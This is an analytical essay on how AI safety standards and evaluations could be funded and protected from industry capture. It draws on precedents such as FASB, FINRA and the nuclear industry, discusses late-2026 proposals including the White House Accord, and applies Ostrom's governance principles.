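If a standard's owner also insures the agents it certifies, it has a reason to be strict, because it pays when one causes harm, but a cap on cover weakens that reason. Suppose the owner earns $20,000 a year in fees and premiums from each customer and covers losses up to $1 million. An agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 million of damage. The owner expects to pay out $10,000 and keep the other $10,000, so it accepts the agent, although the expected damage is $50,000. It would refuse only if the chance of failure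 rose above 2 per cent. If it had to cover the whole $5 million, it would refuse anything above 0.4 per cent.

An owner that sold certificates without insurance would have no such limit, apart from the damage to its reputation when certified agents failed. So insurance should make a standard stricter about ordinary, insurable losses, such as refunds that a customer-service agent wrongly promises. It has much less effect on how strictly the standard treats disasters that cost many times the policy limit, or harm that nobody could trace to a particular agent, because the insurer wouldn't pay for most of it.

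Maintainers of safety tests could earn money in a similar way by keeping the code free and charging for official runs on hidden questions, much as OpenSSL offers a free library and sells support for it. A lab would pay each time it released a model, so the income would continue for as long as the test was useful. But the easiest test to sell to labs is one that every model passes, and its maintainers would lose money by making it harder. Charging the same fee whatever the result would remove the maintainers' direct reward for passing a model, though a lab that did badly could still choose a different test for its next model unless its customers or the law required that one.

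## Would an industry-funded authority end free-riding?

An industry-funded authority would end free-riding only if companies that refused to pay lost something they needed, such as insurance, an auditor's signature or the right to sell in a large market. Several other industries have authorities that can impose such losses, and one that began without penalties did badly. Three proposals for AI took shape in the second half of 2026, but none can yet penalize companies this way. One would be able to if the US government made participation compulsory.

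### How other industries made everyone pay

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation, has written US accounting standards since 1973. For almost thirty years it relied on publication sales and on gifts from accounting firms and companies. The donors had to follow the standards, so they had a reason to want something in return. In 2001, Enron was considering a $500,000 gift to the board that writes international accounting standards. Enron's auditor at Arthur Andersen asked in an email whether the money would give Enron access to the people who made the rules.

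Enron collapsed that December, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. Section 109 of the act replaced the gifts to FASB with a compulsory fee. The board sets its annual budget, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the fee, and public companies share it in proportion to their market value, though the smallest pay nothing. The same section set up a similar fee for a new body that oversees auditors. Every public company needs an audit, and an auditor may not approve a company's accounts while the company owes that body money. FASB has since made its full online standards free, which would have been difficult when it depended on sales.

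The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) charges the US brokers it oversees, partly according to their revenue, staff numbers and trading. By law, nearly all firms that trade securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels has to give up that business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker under a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An AI authority with the power to keep companies out of a market would probably need a public agency behind it too.

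After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry's main US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, and they assessed their own progress. At first the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit sanctions for companies that broke their promises.

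In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They took the emissions that American chemical plants had to report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members over time, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 per cent. Both studies cover the years before the association required outside certification, so they are evidence against the original design but don't show whether the stricter version worked.

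US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its staff and engineers from other companies inspect and rate each plant about every two years, and chief executives learn how their plants compare. No law requires membership, but every operator belongs. The industry's insurer requires it and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Operators also share liability, so if one plant has an accident, the owners of all the others may have to help pay for it.

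*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this pressure worked at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant. The federal regulator closed it in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left soon after. The regulator's power to close plants made the institute's criticism hard to ignore. Nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in different regions, so they could let each other's engineers into their plants without much commercial risk. AI labs compete for the same customers, so they would be more reluctant to do this.

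### Who pays what under a levy

Suppose a new authority needs $30 million a year, slightly more than the 2027 budget request for the US government's testing centre, and three labs have to pay for it. Lab A has 50 per cent of the labs' combined revenue, B has 30 per cent and C has 20 per cent. A and B each use 30 per cent of the labs' combined computing power for training, and C uses 40 per cent.

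| How the authority divides the bill | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue | $15 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| By training compute | $9 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| Half by each | $12 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Equally | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

A would save $6 million if the authority charged by compute rather than revenue. It could argue that the largest training runs tend to produce the most dangerous models, which need the most testing. C would save the same amount if the authority charged by revenue. It could argue that companies should pay according to their means, and that a model's sales show how many people its failures could affect. B would pay $9 million under either system and might have the deciding vote. It would object only to equal shares, which would cost it $1 million more.

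AI revenue is hard to define when a company puts AI into a product it already sells. Google, for example, would have to decide how much of its search income counts. A company that gives its models away would pay little, even if those models needed as much testing as anyone else's. Compute is harder for outsiders to check, and the authority would have to decide whether to count failed runs and the computing that produces training data. A fee based on compute would also be lower for an efficient lab than for a wasteful one with an equally dangerous model. Market value, which Sarbanes-Oxley uses, is easy to look up but is a poor measure of an AI lab inside a much larger company.

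Neither charge is large enough to change how labs train their models. If the three labs spent $30 billion a year on training, the levy would add 0.1 per cent to the cost.

The way the authority divides the bill also affects how big a budget each lab wants. Suppose the three labs benefit equally and their best joint budget is $30 million. With the same diminishing returns as in the five-lab model, a lab paying half the bill would prefer a budget of about $13 million, one paying 30 per cent would prefer $37 million, and one paying 20 per cent would prefer $83 million. A levy therefore stops labs from avoiding the bill but gives the largest payer a reason to keep the authority small. For that reason, the total budget should be outside the payers' control, as it is under section 109.

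Funders' influence is a bigger problem for AI than for accounting. Thousands of companies fund FASB, and even the largest pays only a small share. A lab that pays half of an authority's budget has much more influence, even if the law forces it to pay.

Small companies also need an exemption that doesn't punish growth. If every lab with more than $1 billion in revenue paid 0.1 per cent of all its revenue, a lab would owe $1 million as soon as it crossed the threshold. Charging labs only on revenue above $1 billion would avoid this jump.

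### Hassabis's plan for a federally overseen body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that it could hire leading experts and pay for the computing that large tests need. The plan has no formula for dividing the cost. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the majority to be independent (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

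The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above a threshold as a "frontier" model. It would develop its safety tests in consultation with the labs at first, then gain enough expertise to write its own and keep them secret. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at the start, and replacing those that go out of date or become too easy. Maintaining the tests would therefore be part of the body's job from the beginning, which isn't the case at many of the organisations that now publish tests.

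Participation would be voluntary at first. Participating labs would share models up to 30 days before release and gain some prestige. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. The requirement would also cover foreign and open models, but developers of less capable models would be exempt.

The voluntary stage has a free-rider problem of its own. A lab that submits four models a year could lose 120 days of sales if each review delays release by the full 30 days, while a rival that stays out can launch immediately. The rival also benefits if the tests make the public trust AI more. The compulsory stage would end this free-riding among companies that want American customers, but Hassabis doesn't propose a date for it or say who would decide that the tests work well enough to be required.

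*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. But technology executives didn't necessarily want the same thing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared three plans from the heads of leading labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Altman favoured a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

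Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a body of this kind under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. A draft executive order later stalled. It met public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

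### The labs' own Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly everything else known about the project comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

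According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that the government's testing centre had enough resources and wanted to supplement its existing tests, but nobody had settled how the authority and the centre would divide the work.

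The rules for membership were also undecided. The authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the authority's enforcement powers had not been set out. The founding labs would presumably pay, but none of these reports explains how they would share the cost or whether a lab could stop paying.

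An authority that relies on voluntary payments would be vulnerable, because even a group of three equal payers is unstable in the five-lab model. The founders may have other reasons to stay, since they will influence the standards and may hope to avoid stricter regulation. Multi-year pledges, like those that supported OpenSSL after Heartbleed, would more reliably keep them paying.

Accrediting auditors could eventually give the authority more power. In September the law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that California had just registered inspectors for frontier labs, but that they had no written standard to inspect against. If California or large customers adopted the authority's standard and accepted only its accredited auditors, other labs would have to deal with the authority whether or not they had joined. They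 still would not have to help pay for the standard unless the authority charged for accreditation or added a fee to each audit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

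The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

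An auditor hired in December may therefore have no agreed minimum standards to check against until the end of January. This gap need not matter, because audits have no completion deadline, but without one a company could also keep its December promise by signing a contract and then let the audit drag on.

The accord does little about free-riding because the companies will share very little. Each pays for its own controls and auditor and sets its own minimum standards, so the six companies could end up with six sets of requirements and results that nobody can compare. They agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, but these would need maintenance, and the companies have announced no budget for it.

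| | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standards?** | A new body, at first in consultation with labs | A new body; its leadership is undecided | Each company for itself, with joint meetings on common standards |
| **Who pays?** | Mostly industry, with no formula yet | Presumably the founding labs; no formula reported | Each company pays for its own controls and auditor |
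| **Who can stay out?** | Anyone at first; later, only those without a frontier model on the US market | Membership rules are undecided | Any company |
| **What happens to those who do?** | They miss the prestige at first, and later can't deploy frontier models in the US | Undecided | No legal penalty |
| **Status in early December 2026** | A proposal without government backing in law | Partly confirmed by OpenAI; launch planned by early 2027 | Signed, with the first deadlines on 31 December |

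### Smaller companies and developers of open models

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times. Large labs already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, and Axios predicted that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder.

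In reply, Hassabis proposes exempting everyone below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board. How much the exemption helps depends on how the body updates its threshold. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, most small developers will stay below it. If it stays fixed, they will soon cross it, because in a few years many others will be able to build models that only the largest labs can build now. But a rising threshold would also exempt models that the body had considered dangerous a few years earlier, and these don't become safer when better models appear.

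Start-ups that do reach the frontier would face a cost that depends little on their size. If preparing a model for assessment costs $5 million, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 5 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A levy could help if the authority charged by revenue and tested every frontier model without a separate fee, because the largest labs would then pay for most of their smaller rivals' testing. A fixed fee for each test would instead add to the burden on smaller companies.

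Developers of open models have another difficulty, because they can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would work with the body to fix serious faults discovered after release, which a company can do by updating a model it runs on its own servers. An authority might reasonably require more testing of open models before release, but their developers might have reason to suspect that competitors had written that rule.

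### Strictness towards the companies that pay

FINRA's record partly supports its critics. Kahn writes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, but it based its count on public records.

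*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares an authority funded by labs with the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits a voluntary authority better than a compulsory one. A company that disliked its rating could go to another agency, and the largest funder of a voluntary group can likewise threaten to leave. Under a compulsory levy, a lab would have to pay the same authority however badly its model did, so the authority wouldn't lose income by being strict.

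Nguyen and colleagues propose using only money from outside the industry to fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Labs would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Labs would also sign multi-year agreements to provide money and access to their models, so that they couldn't quietly stop providing either one.

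This division suits maintenance quite well, because repairs give labs much less influence than drafting does. Writing specifications probably costs much less than keeping test software running, so a small amount of neutral money would go further on drafting. The proposal doesn't name a source for that money, and governments and charities have been unreliable funders of upkeep so far. Labs would still have some influence, because they could choose to pay for tools that suited the tests they liked.

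### Rules without penalties

The proposals have drawn more criticism for weak enforcement than for their funding. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who leads the safety non-profit LawZero, told Kahn that he saw the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House had announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs could reduce the risks.

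Zuckerberg answered that the accord was only a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also judged it a positive step in many ways but noted that important questions remained. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A better reason to begin without penalties is that the tests aren't yet reliable enough to justify them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a certificate soon loses its meaning if the model changes. A law requiring labs to pass a poor test could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. For now, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and saying openly that early results are provisional.

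That argument justifies a trial period, but Responsible Care shows the danger of leaving it open-ended. Companies that already benefit from the reputation of belonging to a safety programme have little reason to vote for inspections. Setting a date for the decision, and having someone other than the members make it, would reduce this risk. The authority could also charge the levy from the start and delay only the requirement to pass its tests, because collecting the levy doesn't depend on the tests being accurate.

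An authority's standards may also gain legal force without the authority becoming a regulator. Gadinis argues against a new federal agency because, after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president controls every agency except the Federal Reserve. He prefers the path that international accounting standards took. A London committee founded by the accounting profession wrote them from 1973, and for decades it was effectively a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 the standard-setters became full-time staff with no ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards by law, but governments have not taken over the drafting.

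The move from the club to an independent board took almost thirty years, which is far too slow for AI. It also depended on companies badly wanting access to investors in the United States. An AI authority would need a government, a large group of customers or the labs' insurers to offer a comparable incentive.

### Competition law

U.S. antitrust law limits what rival companies can agree to do. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies that enforce the law. The Department of Justice can already say in a letter whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission can give advisory opinions.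 The experts' answers are anonymous and the Chamber didn't say how many people replied, so the answers are useful mainly for their reasoning.

One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the 1978 *National Society of Professional Engineers* case, in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The second expert took the ruling to mean that if an agreement harms competition, companies may not be able to defend it by showing that it makes AI safer.

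Sharing the cost of maintaining a test carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay a product, because labs that repair a scoring script together still compete on price, quality and release dates. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A 2004 law already reduces the damages that standards organisations can face if they notify the antitrust agencies of their work, although it doesn't protect participating companies. Congress may go further. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July to create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

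The legal risk grows with an authority's power. Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs, which is the kind of agreement the Chamber's experts were asked about. An authority run by three labs might also refuse to accredit a competitor's auditor, or set a fee that a smaller rival couldn't pay. Even the levy would need care, because labs would have to report their revenue or training compute, and a lab that saw its rivals' figures could work out when they were preparing a large new model. The authority's staff could collect the figures in confidence and send each lab only its own bill. But with three labs and a published budget, any two could compare their bills and calculate the third lab's.

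## Who should decide what changes, and how can capture be prevented?

Maintainers should be able to repair a standard without asking everyone who uses it, but they shouldn't decide alone how strict it is. These two powers are hard to separate in practice. The people who do and fund the upkeep know the standard best, and nobody wants to lose their help, so they gain influence over its content regardless of the formal rules. They can then capture the standard, meaning they bend it to their own interest. But some of them contribute only because they get a say, and they may stop if they lose it.

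Economists call this reluctance to invest without control the hold-up problem. Suppose an auditing firm could spend $100,000 on software that works with a lab's free safety test, and would earn $150,000 from it. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the lab will later change the test and make the software useless, the firm can expect to earn only $90,000, so it won't build the software. The firm might build it if it had a say in decisions about the test, but then the lab would have less control over a test that it pays to maintain.

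### Who sits on the European AI committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, doesn't publish a list of its members. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people who said on LinkedIn that they took part, or whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

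The true industry share could be quite different, because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share would be between 39 per cent (if none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy) and 68 per cent (if all of them did). Consultants are probably keener than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, so the estimated share may be somewhat too high.

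In January 2025 the European Commission told the campaign group that industry still made up the majority of the experts. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a questionnaire had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both answers could be right, depending on who counts as independent. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's count were classed as independent, the industry share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. Outsiders can't check, because the questionnaire results are on a closed platform. The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

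The Commission defends industry's role mainly on the grounds that the work needs people who know how companies build AI, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, since these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their experts' employers secret, since a rule could require disclosure without excluding anyone. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, including by running a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

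Counting participants is also a poor way to measure influence, because national delegations vote on the drafts and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had given very similar opinions, and that they turned out to have the same line manager. The expert was anonymous, but a former representative of European consumers described similar cases under her own name.

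An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the standards work and at most five do the writing, so a few well-prepared outsiders can influence the drafting. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. It is one of four organisations that the EU funds to represent small companies, consumers, workers and the environment. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects, but they have no vote.

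The campaign group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews standards before it approves them, so her call for more openness was only a suggestion (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). EU law gives the public a right to see finished harmonised standards. She pointed out in an April letter that the Court of Justice hadn't decided whether this right extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

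### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

Moving a project to a neutral foundation is a common remedy for one company's dominance. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied how this affected contributions to PyTorch, free software for building neural networks. Meta created PyTorch and had the final say over its direction until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. A board that included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AMD took over the major decisions. The licence stayed the same, so the companies gained a share of control but no new right to use the software.

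Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and worked out their employers from email addresses and online profiles. They compared company employees with people who had no known company affiliation, before and after the change. They treated the six months before the announcement separately because a few companies already knew about the plan. They also compared chipmakers with other companies. As a check, they used TensorFlow, Google's rival software, because control of it hadn't changed.

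The chance that a contributor from an outside company changed PyTorch's code in a given month rose from about 11 to 15 per cent, an increase of about 35 per cent. (Yue and Nagle give about 25 per cent because they divide by the later rate.) Relative to unaffiliated contributors, the increase was statistically significant in the six months before the announcement. Afterwards it was about the same size, but the estimate was too noisy to be significant.

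The increase came from chipmakers, while application developers and cloud providers contributed no more than before. The hold-up problem explains this well. A chipmaker has to write code that makes its chips work with PyTorch, and that work is wasted if whoever controls PyTorch stops supporting the chips, whereas an application developer who fixes a bug benefits straight away.

Meta's contributions rose before the announcement and then fell sharply, to about their earlier level or slightly below. The project as a whole gained very little. Meta's employees had made 71 per cent of the changes over PyTorch's history and other companies' employees 18 per cent, so a 9 per cent fall in Meta's work would cancel out a 35 per cent rise in the other companies' work.

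Meta chose when to hand over PyTorch and may have planned to cut back anyway, so the loss of control didn't necessarily cause the fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain. The April 2025 draft of *Igniting Innovation* calls it small, while the abstract of another version calls it significant. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the small net gain does little to promote the foundation's services. Meta also kept some control, since in July 2024 its employees were still the only people who could give code final approval.

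Companies whose products depend on a safety test, such as auditors that build services around it, are the closest equivalent of chipmakers. Neutral control might persuade them to contribute more. Labs that only run the test are more like application developers, so a transfer like Petri's may increase their trust in the results without leading them to contribute much.

### Who controls the Model Context Protocol

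The Model Context Protocol is a common technical standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. It doesn't cover model safety, but Anthropic gave up control of it much as Meta did with PyTorch, donating it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new part of the Linux Foundation. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists eight "platinum" members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

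Member companies pay for the foundation, and the platinum members make most of its decisions. Each platinum member has a seat on the governing board and a say in the budget and which new projects to accept, as The Stack reported. Each also has a representative on the technical committee, according to Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members, about 5 per cent of them platinum. Gold members, the next tier, shared one board representative. Nalley, who works for AWS, chairs the board, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists a Google manager as treasurer.

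The foundation is more open than JTC 21 in at least one way: anyone can watch its technical committee's meetings. It has also helped rivals work together. In January 2026 it launched a protocol extension, developed jointly by OpenAI and Anthropic, that lets tools show forms and charts inside a chat. Nalley credits the neutral structure for this cooperation, though as chair he has an interest in saying so. Nobody seems to have compared contributions before and after the transfer, as Yue and Nagle did for PyTorch. In February, Anthropic still employed at least one of the protocol's core maintainers, and the foundation had not finished the formal rules for making changes.

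A board of paying companies is better suited to governing a connection protocol than a safety test. All eight platinum members lose if the protocol stops working, and they will notice quickly. But they might all gain if a safety test became easier, so dividing control among eight rivals would offer little protection against that.

### Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom's design principles for lasting institutions can help find weaknesses like this in a standard's rules. In plain words, they are:

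1. Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use or change it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also give more.
3. People affected by the rules can help change them.
4. Someone answerable to the users checks the resource and how people treat it.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
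7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Large systems have several layers, with smaller groups inside bigger ones.

The principles can apply to software as well as pastures. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) uses them to examine the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which has more than 6,700 contributors a year. Each part of the kernel has maintainers who check changes before passing them to Linus Torvalds, the project's founder. In 2021 the kernel's leaders banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address after researchers there deliberately submitted faulty code. This penalty was less graduated than Ostrom's principles recommend. Zhou and Ianchenko conclude that successful governance tends to follow those principles, but they looked at only two systems, the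 Linux kernel and the global trade in electronic waste.

The table applies the principles to one open test collection, one formal committee and one planned industry authority.

| Principle | Inspect Evals | JTC 21 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Clear boundaries** | Partial: maintainers approve code contributors but can't see most users | Partial: national bodies appoint experts, but the public can't see who employs them | Undecided: no membership rules yet |
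| **2. Giving in proportion to taking** | Weak: heavy users can contribute nothing | Weak: companies can use a standard without sending experts | Undecided: no reported formula for sharing costs |
| **3. A say for those affected** | Weak: users can report faults, but maintainers decide | Partial: the public can comment, but only national bodies vote | Weak so far: three labs are designing it |
| **4. Monitoring** | Partial: maintainers check tests but not who free-rides | Partial: the Commission gets a report every six months, but minutes are closed | Partial: the plan includes accredited auditors |
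| **5. Graduated penalties** | Weak: maintainers can refuse code but can't penalise free-riders | Weak: the Commission can reject a standard, but this doesn't penalise whoever obstructed it | Undecided: no enforcement powers yet |
| **6. Quick settlement of disputes** | Partial: a maintainer can settle most disputes over code, but users have no clear route of appeal | Weak: one dispute delayed work by more than a year | Undecided: no reported procedure |
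| **7. Freedom to organise** | Good: the British government lets a nonprofit run it | Good: EU law recognises the standards bodies | Partial: the White House encouraged it, but no law recognises it |
| **8. Several layers** | Partial: authors maintain their own tests under a shared register | Good: national, European and Commission levels | Undecided: its relationship with the US testing centre isn't settled |

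None of the three has a good answer on penalties or on matching contributions to benefits. Garrido-Merchán argues that technical design can enforce a group's rules, as licences do. The maintainers of a test collection could use this to penalise free-riders in stages. They might first give slower support to a large company that never helps, and later refuse it access to the hidden questions. The public tests would stay free for everyone.

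### Rivals in a race, and people outside the group

Ostrom mostly studied small, stable communities. Frontier labs are few enough to watch each other, which helps, but they are rivals in a fast race and may not expect to deal with each other for long. Suppose a lab gains 3 units by breaking a shared rule once, then loses 1 unit in every later year that the arrangement survives. If the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the expected loss is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 units, and the lab is better off keeping the rule. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected loss is only 1.5 units, and the lab is better off breaking it.

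A bigger problem is that most of the people at risk are outside the group. Farmers who ruin their irrigation system lose their own crops, but if labs weaken a test for dangerous abilities, much of the harm may fall on people who have never heard of the test. A group of labs could even follow Ostrom's principles to protect an easy test, with clear membership, fair dues and swift penalties for any member that published a harder one. The third principle would prevent this only if the group counted the public among the people affected by its rules.

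Supporters of nested governance reply that no single group should hold all the power. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, combines Ostrom's principles with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that divides change in a population into the effects of competition between groups and within them. Harré argues that institutions affect the balance between competition within groups, which may reward selfish behaviour, and competition between groups, which often rewards cooperation.

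Suppose labs belong to two groups with separate safety tests, and each group earns $10 billion a year. Careful labs earn $8 billion in the strict group and $2 billion in the lax one. Careless labs spend less on safety, so their revenue grows by 10 per cent while careful labs' revenue stays the same. The careful labs' share of the whole market falls from 50 to 48 per cent. Now suppose customers and regulators prefer the strict group, which adds 30 percentage points to the revenue growth of every lab in it. The careful labs' share of the whole market rises to 52 per cent, even though it falls slightly within each group.

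This works only if customers and regulators can tell which test is stricter, and if there is more than one group to choose from. If a single authority covered all frontier labs, a government or another outside body would have to judge its tests directly.

In one JTC 21 dispute, a higher level corrected a lower one. Some companies wanted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality-management standard, but it covers risks to an organisation, whereas the law is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged this in the international committee until Europeans compared the text with the law. JTC 21 agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled the international version unsuitable. The argument delayed the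 start of work by more than a year.

Extra layers can also favour the largest companies, which can afford to attend meetings at every level. An extra layer gives little protection if the same companies dominate it too. The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, and would need about twice the resources to do so.

### Safeguards against capture

One safeguard is to give votes to people who don't fund the standard. Suppose a board has seven seats for funders and five for academics, auditors and representatives of the public, and making a test easier takes eight votes. The funders would need at least one vote from outside their group. Maintainers could still make repairs that don't affect strictness, so contributors would keep the control they need to protect their work. An outside body should choose the five non-funders so that the funders can't pick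 their friends. The non-funders also need paid time to prepare. Each corporate group should have only one vote, however many national offices or consultants represent it.

Capping each funder's share of the budget reduces the damage a funder can do by threatening to leave, but it can also reduce the budget. Suppose three labs and some outside donors fund an authority that needs $30 million a year, and no lab may provide more than 20 per cent of the total. If the outside donors give $12 million, each lab can give $6 million and the authority gets its full budget. If the donors give only $4 million, each lab can give only $2 million, and the total is $10 million. A looser rule would let labs give more if they paid several years in advance.

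Caps on funding don't limit the influence a company gains by contributing labour. A company that writes most of the code, as Meta did at PyTorch, has power whatever fee it pays. Maintainers could require each significant change to be approved by someone who doesn't work for the author's employer, though small projects may struggle to find enough reviewers.

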